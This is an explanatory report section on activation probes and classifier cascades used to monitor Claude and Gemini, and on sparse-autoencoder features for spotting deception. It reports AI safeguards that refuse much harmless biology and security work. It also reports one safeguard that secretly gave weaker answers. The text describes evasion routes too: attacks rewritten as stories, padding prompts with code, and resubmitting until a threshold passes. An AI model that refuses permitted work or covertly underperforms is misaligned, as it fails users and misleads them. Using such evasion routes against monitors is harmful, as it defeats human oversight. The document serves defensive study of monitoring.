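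Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for lie detectors. They think a detector could plausibly contribute to a wider set of auditing tools even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. But they think current methods are far from supporting a confident claim about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal. Smith and colleagues add that a developer would need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before responding to its alarms with a costly step such as pausing a deployment.

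## Anthropic's production classifiers: from 5.5% escalated to 0.05% refused

Anthropic has tried McKenzie and colleagues' proposed arrangement on real traffic, with a probe as a first filter and a classifier that needs more compute behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An alarm blocks Claude's answer, so each false alarm leaves someone without an answer to a harmless question.

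The "constitution" is a list of rules about what Claude may help with. Anthropic uses it to generate synthetic conversations for training the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

### A probe in front of a classifier

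The first generation of the system, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. The new generation classifies the prompt and reply together, as an *exchange*, because a harmful reply can look harmless without the prompt.

The first stage is a linear probe, like the one in the burglary example, except that it reads activations from all of Claude's layers and updates its score with every token Claude writes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

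If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a copy of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task. This classifier reads the text and not Claude's activations. Each stage produces a *logit*, the total that the logistic function converts into a score, and the system combines the two:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

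Suppose a toxicology student's question gets a logit of 3 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The final logit is −0.15, a score of 0.46. If the classifier had given it a logit of 2, the final logit would have been 2.55 and the score 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would answer in the first case and refuse in the second.

In earlier tests with the same kind of pair, equal weights were close to the best. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for those tests on the same data they used to measure the result, as the brain-imaging researchers did with their voxels. This probably did little harm, since they tuned a single number on about 7,000 exchanges.

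### Keeping one stray token from raising an alarm

The system can stop a reply at any token, so a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 chances to stop the reply wrongly. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the system would cut off about 1% of harmless replies of that length.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose 15 harmless tokens have logits of −4 and one odd token has a logit of 10. The odd token alone would score 0.99995, but the average logit is about −3.1, which gives a score of 0.04. Sixteen consecutive tokens with logits of 2 would score 0.88, even though each logit is far below 10. In deployment, the system uses a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number. Windows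 much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

The second defence is in the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful reply often starts with harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would be penalised for low scores on those opening sentences in harmful exchanges and for high scores on the same sentences in harmless ones. It would settle on a score near 0.5 for text that is perfectly innocent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the token at position t a weight of

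wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions)

where zₜ is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest logits. A harmless-looking opening gets hardly any weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without penalty.

The same weights increase the penalty for isolated false alarms. If a harmless reply has averaged logits of −3 at 99 positions and 3 at one, that one position receives 80% of the weight, and the penalty is about 31 times what it would be with equal weights. This suits a system in which a single high score ends the reply.

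To test the two techniques, Cunningham and colleagues set every probe's threshold to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, then counted how many recorded attacks each probe let through. Probes with neither technique let through the most attacks, probes with only one let through fewer, and probes with both let through the fewest. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks.

### How the error rates of a cascade combine

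Let f₁ be the share of benign exchanges that the first stage escalates, and f₂ the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage then flags. Define d₁ and d₂ in the same way for harmful exchanges. For the whole cascade,

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ and detection rate = d₁ × d₂

As McKenzie and colleagues argued, the first threshold can be loose because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, whereas the cascade can never detect more than d₁. Loosening the first threshold raises f₁ but usually lowers f₂, because the additional exchanges are less suspicious and easier to clear.

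f₂ is the second stage's false-positive rate on benign exchanges that the probe has already escalated, which may differ from its rate on all benign traffic. Multiplying the two stages' rates on ordinary traffic therefore gives the cascade's rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose the probe escalates 5.5% of benign exchanges, and the second stage alone would flag 0.1% of them. With independent errors, the cascade flags 5.5% × 0.1%, or 550 in 10 million. If the probe escalates every benign exchange that the second stage would flag, the cascade flags 10,000 in 10 million, the same as the second stage alone, so the probe saves computation but prevents no false refusals.

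Anthropic's two stages can't be fully independent, since the probe's logit makes up more than half of the final score and is already high in every escalated exchange. Any gain in accuracy has to come from averaging two scores, which also works best when their errors differ. Suppose that benign scores from each detector follow a bell curve, harmful scores average four standard deviations higher, and the threshold allows 0.1% false positives. One detector alone catches 82% of harmful cases. Averaging the scores of two detectors catches 99.5% if their errors are independent, but only 87% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

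Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their detectors ranked a set of attempted attacks. The probe's rankings matched those of the text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 less closely than a smaller text classifier's did, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

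This is good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they also make different mistakes on harmless requests, which affects the rate of false refusals. There is one hint that they do. With thresholds that refused the same share of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Some of the probe's false alarms therefore seem to be on requests that the text classifiers would not flag, so the second stage has a chance to clear them.

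The saving in computation is easier to verify. An earlier version of the cascade used a text classifier as its first stage, which needed about a third as much computation as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Each exchange therefore took on average 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the computation of a second-stage check. With a probe that needs almost no computation and escalates 5.5%, the average is about 0.055. That is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

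### The December 2025 trial

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a *shadow deployment*, which normally means scoring live conversations without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about 1 in every 110 escalations. A system that refused everything the probe escalated would therefore have refused about 110 times as many requests as one that refused only what the full system flagged.

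Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three others. They call a breach serious when an attack yields detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Relative cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
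| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The final system refuses more traffic than either of the two before it, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. Its refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the first row of the table, which is Anthropic's later implementation of the first-generation system. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is measured from the 0.38% published for that generation in 2025.

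The final system also has the lowest breach rate, but this is based on one breach in 198,000 queries. The cascade of text classifiers had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with a 48% chance of one or none, so the data can't show which of the two is more secure.

Calibration on public data predicted the production rates only roughly. Anthropic had set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Anthropic tested the two systems on different Claude models, so their users may have differed too. It is harmless to users if a weapons classifier refuses only a half or a third of the predicted share of traffic, but a developer with a higher proportion of chemists among its users than WildChat has could easily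 see more refusals than predicted.

### What a flag rate leaves open

Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.05% a flag rate and define it as the share of queries refused, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic's summary calls it "a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries", which is a false-positive rate. Since harmful queries are rare, 0.05% is a safe upper limit for the false-positive rate. The summary may make the system look worse than it is, because taken literally it implies that nearly all of the 5,000 flags in 10 million exchanges were mistakes.

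Epidemiologists call the earlier formula for recovering a base rate from a flag rate the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With a flag rate r of 0.05% and an assumed detection rate of 90%, the base rate and precision vary widely with the false-positive rate f.

| False-positive rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.049% | 1 in 90,000 | 2% |
| 0.04% | 1 in 9,000 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 1 in 3,600 | 50% |
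| 0.005% | 1 in 2,000 | 90% |

All five rows fit the published figure equally well. The detection rate has little effect on precision, which is approximately 1 − f/r when harmful cases are rare. But the base rates in the table depend on it, and would double if the system caught only 45% of harmful exchanges.

The practical way to choose between the rows is to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. If reviewers can tell which are harmful, reading 400 randomly chosen flags would estimate the precision to within about five percentage points and take one person 33 hours, at five minutes per flag. Cunningham and colleagues report no such review.

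### Claude Fable 5 and its broad classifiers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which raised far more false alarms. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. When one of them fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. This *fallback* makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would. According to Anthropic's system card, however, developers who used the API had their requests blocked unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

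Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate is not directly comparable to 0.05% because a session contains many exchanges, each of which can trigger a classifier. If each session had 20 exchanges that triggered independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. The classifiers also covered a much wider range of requests, and Anthropic deliberately made most requests related to biology and chemistry fall back.

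An average over all sessions doesn't show how unevenly such alarms are distributed. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be only 4%, yet biologists would hardly be able to use the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar pattern in outside tests, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in one general index, refusals on about 35% of tasks in a test of long agent work, and refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions asked by the testing company Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

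An anonymous tester put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable through Anthropic's coding tool. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 6%. A gap as large as the one between school biology and virology, which the tester emphasized, would arise about one time in ten if the classifiers treated the two subjects alike.

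None of the 15 questions on computer security triggered a block either, in contrast to Vals AI's result. The tester suggests the cybersecurity classifier may respond to practical work with code rather than to questions about concepts.

Users complained that the classifiers blocked requests that had little to do with either subject. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to rewrite a widely used genomics program in another programming language. The classifiers flagged the request at once, presumably because of what the program is for. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists a bug report about a blocked attempt to edit a security architect's CV, and quotes an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a biosecurity flag. Anecdotes like these help identify what a classifier mistakenly responds to, but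 they can't establish a rate.

One safeguard initially gave users no way to recognise and report false alarms. When Fable detected work on developing frontier AI models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have seen only a poor answer, with no sign of what had caused it. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

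### Which of the classifiers read activations

These complaints are evidence about activation monitoring only if the classifier behind them uses activations, as the cybersecurity safeguard does. Anthropic's system card describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model classifier. The final decision combines both verdicts, as in Constitutional Classifiers++. In one test of software exploitation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The card gives no matching false-positive rate for ordinary programming.

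Anthropic describes its detectors for biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development only as "classifiers". These may include probes, but nothing Anthropic has published about them establishes this, so the best-documented false alarms, which are in biology, can't be attributed to probes. Many of those false alarms also weren't detector errors in the usual sense, because Anthropic had asked for a classifier that blocked nearly all of biology.

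### The safety margin and its critics

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends the breadth of the cybersecurity classifiers as a "safety margin". The company blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier, because the requests just beyond the boundary are mostly low-risk. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For biology, it also said that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

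Low precision is justified if a missed attack does vastly more harm than a false alarm, which is plausible for biological weapons. But how wide the margin should be depends on how many additional attacks it stops, and Anthropic has not published that number. Google, which also runs a cascade, does assign explicit weights to the two kinds of error.

Some critics objected to the restrictions themselves. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. A perfectly accurate classifier would not resolve that complaint. Other critics objected to the errors. Patro concluded that Fable was not useful for research-level computer science. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

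The first major change made false alarms more common. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say by how much.

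Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update to the biology classifier. The company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests the company now considers acceptable, so by that standard the launch classifier's precision in biology was at most 15%.

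Fewer fallbacks don't by themselves show that the classifier improved, because raising its threshold would also reduce them while missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no detection rate before or after the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back in August, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

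What counts as a false positive also depends on the policy. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By this definition, a company could lower its false-positive rate by declaring that it meant to block more. A virologist blocked for asking a harmless question would then not be counted. The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

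Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting separates some harmless users from dangerous ones by who they are, which a classifier can't do when both send the same request.

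## Google's Gemini probes: a threshold set by weighting the errors

Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, has published how it weighs false alarms against missed attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each type of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total.

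### Attacks and ordinary security work

Requests for cyberattacks are hard to pick out because they look like benign requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that the abilities that help defenders find and patch flaws can also help attackers exploit them. The Gemini study's examples include two short technical questions about breaking into a website. The benign one asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in web software, and the attack asks how to carry out an SQL injection, which sends unauthorized commands to a database through a website's input fields.

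Kramár and colleagues therefore tested several types of benign traffic separately. Some prompts were ordinary ones unrelated to security. Others, which the team calls "hard negatives", were benign security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks. The team also tested synthetic conversations that discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious, and coding requests padded with whole codebases to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

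The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini and process only the user's input, so they can't detect whether Gemini refused. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

### The weighted error

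False alarms on ordinary traffic count 50, missed attacks count 5, and false alarms on benign security questions count 2. The score is

(50 × false-positive rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × share of attacks missed + 2 × false-positive rate on security questions) / 57

where each rate is an average over the test sets of that type. (The formula in the study could also mean that every test set gets its own weight, but only this version reproduces the published scores.) The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments scored 2.64%, and missed attacks account for more than half of that.

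The validation set contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the threshold depended on the ratio of 50 to 5, and the weight of 2 did not affect it. In effect, the rule lowers the threshold as long as each additional percentage point of false alarms catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks. The team deliberately used validation prompts unrelated to coding and only coding requests as the ordinary prompts in the test, to see how a threshold set on one type of traffic performs on another.

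### When an alarm is worth raising

Weights like these follow from a general rule. Let H be the harm that an alarm prevents if the request really is an attack, and C the cost of a false alarm. If a request with a given score has probability P of being an attack, an alarm prevents an expected harm of PH and has an expected cost of (1 − P)C. The alarm is worthwhile when

PH > (1 − P)C, or equivalently P > C / (C + H)

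If stopping an attack is worth 9,999 false alarms, the developer should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 10,000, even though nearly all the alarms close to that threshold will be false.

P depends on the base rate π as well as on the score. Let L be the number of times more common the score is among attacks than among benign requests. By Bayes' rule the odds of an attack are L × π/(1 − π), so the alarm is worthwhile when

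L > (C / H) × (1 − π) / π

If stopping an attack is worth 1,000 false alarms and 1 in 100,000 requests is an attack, a score must be about 100 times as common among attacks as among benign requests to justify a flag. If 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack, any score more common among attacks than among benign requests is enough. Two companies that use the same probe and weigh the errors the same way should therefore set different thresholds if attacks make up a larger share of one company's requests.

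### What the Gemini weights imply

A weight of 50 against 5 seems to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a missed attack. But the weights apply to error rates, and there are far more benign requests than attacks. With a false-positive rate f and a detection rate d, the average cost per request is

C(1 − π)f + Hπ(1 − d)

The threshold that minimises this also minimises 50f + 5(1 − d) if C(1 − π) is ten times Hπ. Solving for H/C gives how many false alarms one stopped attack is worth. The last column gives H/C for a ratio of 50 to 1, which Kramár and colleagues used earlier in the project.

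| Base rate of attacks | Implied false alarms per attack, weights 50 and 5 | Implied false alarms per attack, weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |

If attacks are as rare as 1 in 100,000, the published weights imply that stopping one attack is worth 10,000 false alarms. This might be reasonable if an alarm only sends the request to another classifier. It is harder to defend if each alarm refuses a paying customer and most of the attacks are beginners' questions about SQL injection. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by the rarity of attacks and by their wish to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but they give no base rate and no estimate of the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell how much of the weighting reflects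 the rarity of attacks and how much reflects a judgement about harm.

Estimating H would be difficult. The cyber risk modelling in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* addresses part of it by focusing on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. But if the attacker can get the same help from another model, an alarm prevents less harm than the attack would have caused. C isn't constant, because once reviewers have more alarms than they can read, each additional false alarm delays a real one, and Axelsson's security officer would have stopped paying attention by then.

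The weight of 2 for security questions is similarly ambiguous. It is 25 times smaller than the weight for ordinary prompts, which suggests that Google cares little about inconveniencing security professionals, but how much each false alarm counts also depends on how common security questions are. If they make up about 4% of benign traffic, a false alarm on a security question counts about as much as one on an ordinary prompt, and if they make up 1%, it counts about four times as much. Kramár and colleagues say that occasionally flagging such questions is acceptable, so they probably chose the low weight at least partly because they think these false alarms matter less.

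### Results with two sets of weights

The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks, and published the results for both weights. The table gives the selected design's error rates at each weight, and those of two Gemini models that the team prompted to classify the same requests.

| | Probe, missed attacks count 5 | Probe, missed attacks count 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
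|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.37% | 0.74% | 0.25% |
| Benign security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Benign multi-turn security talk | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Very long | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
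| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

If 100 of 10 million short requests a day were attacks like those in the test, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise 70,000 false alarms with the higher weight. With the lower weight, it would catch about 83 and raise 21,000. Each additional attack caught therefore adds about 6,000 false alarms. At this base rate, the higher weight implies accepting up to 10,000 false alarms per additional attack caught and the lower weight up to 2,000, so each threshold is consistent with its own weights.

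The choice of weights also changes which detector scores best. When missed attacks have a weight of 5, Flash has the lowest score at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21% and the selected probe at 2.64%. When they have a weight of 1, the probe has the lowest at 0.88%, followed by Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The prompted models made the same errors under both weightings because they answer yes or no and have no threshold to adjust.

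Changing the weights after seeing the results is a sensible way to find out what one wants from a monitor, but the final weights then reflect a preferred set of error rates rather than an independent estimate of how bad each type of error is.

### Which users get the false alarms

The probe flags benign security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. If the errors are independent, a programmer who sends 20 ordinary prompts in a day has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, while a security engineer who asks 20 security questions has a 75% chance. A single false-positive rate for the whole service would mostly reflect ordinary prompts. It would be 0.76% if security questions were 1% of benign traffic and 1.3% if they were 10%, though in the second case about half of all false alarms would fall on security questions.

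Whether the probe or Flash raises fewer false alarms also depends on the mix of traffic. Both catch the same share of short attacks, but Flash raises fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary prompts and about twice as many on security questions. On these figures, the probe would raise fewer false alarms overall if more than about 6% of short benign requests concerned security.

The false alarm rates for security traffic are much less certain than the rate for ordinary prompts, which comes from 33,132 examples. Kramár and colleagues don't give the size of the security test sets, but the percentages fit 10 false alarms in 149 single questions and 7 in 61 conversations. If so, the true rate could be from about 4% to 12% for single questions and from 6% to 22% for conversations. There are too few cases to show that conversations trigger false alarms more often than single questions.

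### Why long prompts set off more alarms

A probe scores every token, but those scores have to be combined into one verdict on the whole prompt. If any token can raise an alarm, each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the probe would wrongly stop about 1% of 1,000-token replies and flag 99.99% of benign 900,000-token prompts. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones, even if their content is no more suspicious.

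The opposite approach is to average the scores of all the tokens, but then a long harmless prompt can hide a short attack. Suppose 50 tokens of a malicious request each score 10, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around them each score −4. The average is −3.999, almost the same as the −4 that the harmless code would score alone.

Kramár and colleagues measured both failures. Most of their designs have several *heads*, each with its own learned way of scoring tokens. Their MultiMax design adds up the highest token score from each head.

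| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted towards important tokens (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest token from each of 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest token from each of 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
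| Highest running average over a few tokens | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest 10-token weighted average (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The 20-head version of MultiMax had a false alarm rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82% on long ones. The number of heads probably matters because every head's maximum grows with prompt length. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 would average 4.8. That increase would raise the total by about 32 standard deviations with twenty heads and 16 with ten. Results for these designs also varied considerably between training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

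An *attention* probe learns how much weight to give each token, but dilution still affects it because the weights have to add up to 1 across the prompt. If each of the 50 malicious tokens gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, together they receive 94% of the weight in a 500-token prompt and less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues write that this design suffers from false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks.

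The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. As in Anthropic's system, averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one stray token from raising an alarm. A 50-token attack still fills entire windows, no matter how much code surrounds it. This design missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. Longer prompts still have more windows, and so more chances for error, but each window is much less likely to cross the threshold by chance. The running average in the table works similarly but gives half its weight to the latest token, so it smooths much less.

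A probe can have a low false-positive rate on short prompts and a much higher one on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 probe designs. The final design flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts but 1.7% of long ones. Overall, it did about as well as the selected probe.

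An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long benign prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. A developer could instead use a higher threshold for longer prompts. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% would take a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 5.6 for a million. That is a modest increase, but real scores may have longer tails, which would require a larger one. Raising the threshold with length would also help attackers, who could add harmless code to a request until the threshold was high enough for it to pass.

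An evaluation that uses only AUROC can miss this problem. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of combining token scores to detect false statements made up by language models. Taking the maximum worked better than averaging, and for one model its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. But the AUROC for each limit compares true and false answers written under that limit. If longer answers raised all the maximum scores equally, the AUROC would stay the same while a fixed threshold produced more false alarms.

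The long prompts in the Gemini study are artificial, and nearly all of them are close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues report no error rates for lengths in between, such as a 50-page document or a single code file. The 1.2% false alarm rate for long prompts comes from only 10 false alarms in 812 prompts. The true rate could be as low as 0.7%, the same as for short prompts, or as high as about 2%.

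### A cascade with two thresholds

Joshua Engels, who led the study's work with AlphaEvolve, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification, but he lists efficiency as one of the exceptions. The Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models, so the team tried using a probe for most requests and a language model for the difficult ones.

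Google's cascade has two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower one passes, a request that scores above the upper one raises an alarm, and a prompted Gemini model decides anything in between. In Anthropic's system, the probe can't raise an alarm without the other classifier. Google's design avoids running Gemini on the most suspicious requests, but if the probe scores a harmless request above the upper threshold, no second check corrects the false alarm.

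Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave the lowest weighted error, below the 2.04% for Flash alone and the 2.64% for the probe alone. (One passage in the appendix gives the share as 3%.) These were the cases on which the probe was least certain and most likely to be wrong. Sending a random 8% would have reduced the error only to about 2.59%. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong. A cheaper version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

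Kramár and colleagues urge caution about the order of these methods because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. A prompted model's interval reflects the limited number of test examples. A probe's interval reflects how much its score might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 61 benign security conversations.

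The team also chose the best cascade by comparing different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it could still account for part of a narrow lead over Flash. The 8% comes from a test collection in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic. A service would have to measure how many of its own requests fall between the two thresholds before estimating the cost.

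Neither the probe nor the cascade is a strong defence against people who try to evade it. For the story test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and the team used a language model to check that the replies were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The best cascade does avoid one weakness by using fixed thresholds. Kramár and colleagues point out that if a system switched randomly between stricter and looser thresholds, an attacker could resubmit a request until it got through.

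### What Google has not published about live traffic

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed probes that now run in versions of Gemini available to users. They don't identify the design or thresholds in use, or explain what happens to a flagged request. They also don't report a flag rate, precision or an estimate of how common attacks are, so there is no equivalent of Anthropic's 0.05%, which sets an upper limit on false alarms. The study's 0.7% comes from a test set containing only coding requests, so the rate on live traffic could be quite different.

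Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes how the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its consumer products after launch. The reviewers' verdicts on the probes' alarms could help Google estimate some of the missing figures, including the base rate, which its error weights don't specify.

Google has since let vetted defenders use its newest model without the usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). These security professionals routinely ask the questions that the probe flagged most often. Removing them from the monitored traffic reduces false alarms without changing the threshold, and makes an alarm on any remaining security question more likely to be correct.

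## Dictionary features as alarms: Anthropic's panel and the measured accuracy

Google needed 1,928 labelled examples of short attacks to train its cyberattack probes. A developer who worries that a model might deceive its users or cheat on its training tasks may have few or no real examples. Dictionary features seem to avoid this problem, because a sparse autoencoder learns them from unlabelled text and the developer only has to find the ones with relevant names. In 2026, Anthropic used a panel of these features to search its models' training transcripts.

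### From an activation to a named feature

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates a strength, zero or higher, for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the original activation. Training minimises

(squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

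The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation uses only a few features. The dictionary can have many more features than the activation has dimensions, with tens of thousands for a small research model and a million in one Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The second term also removes information. Suppose the directions are at right angles to one another and one contributes an amount a to the activation. The strength that minimises the total is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a contribution of 2 gets a strength of 1.8, and any contribution below 0.2 gets a strength of zero. An activation could therefore contain a faint trace of deception that doesn't show up in its features.

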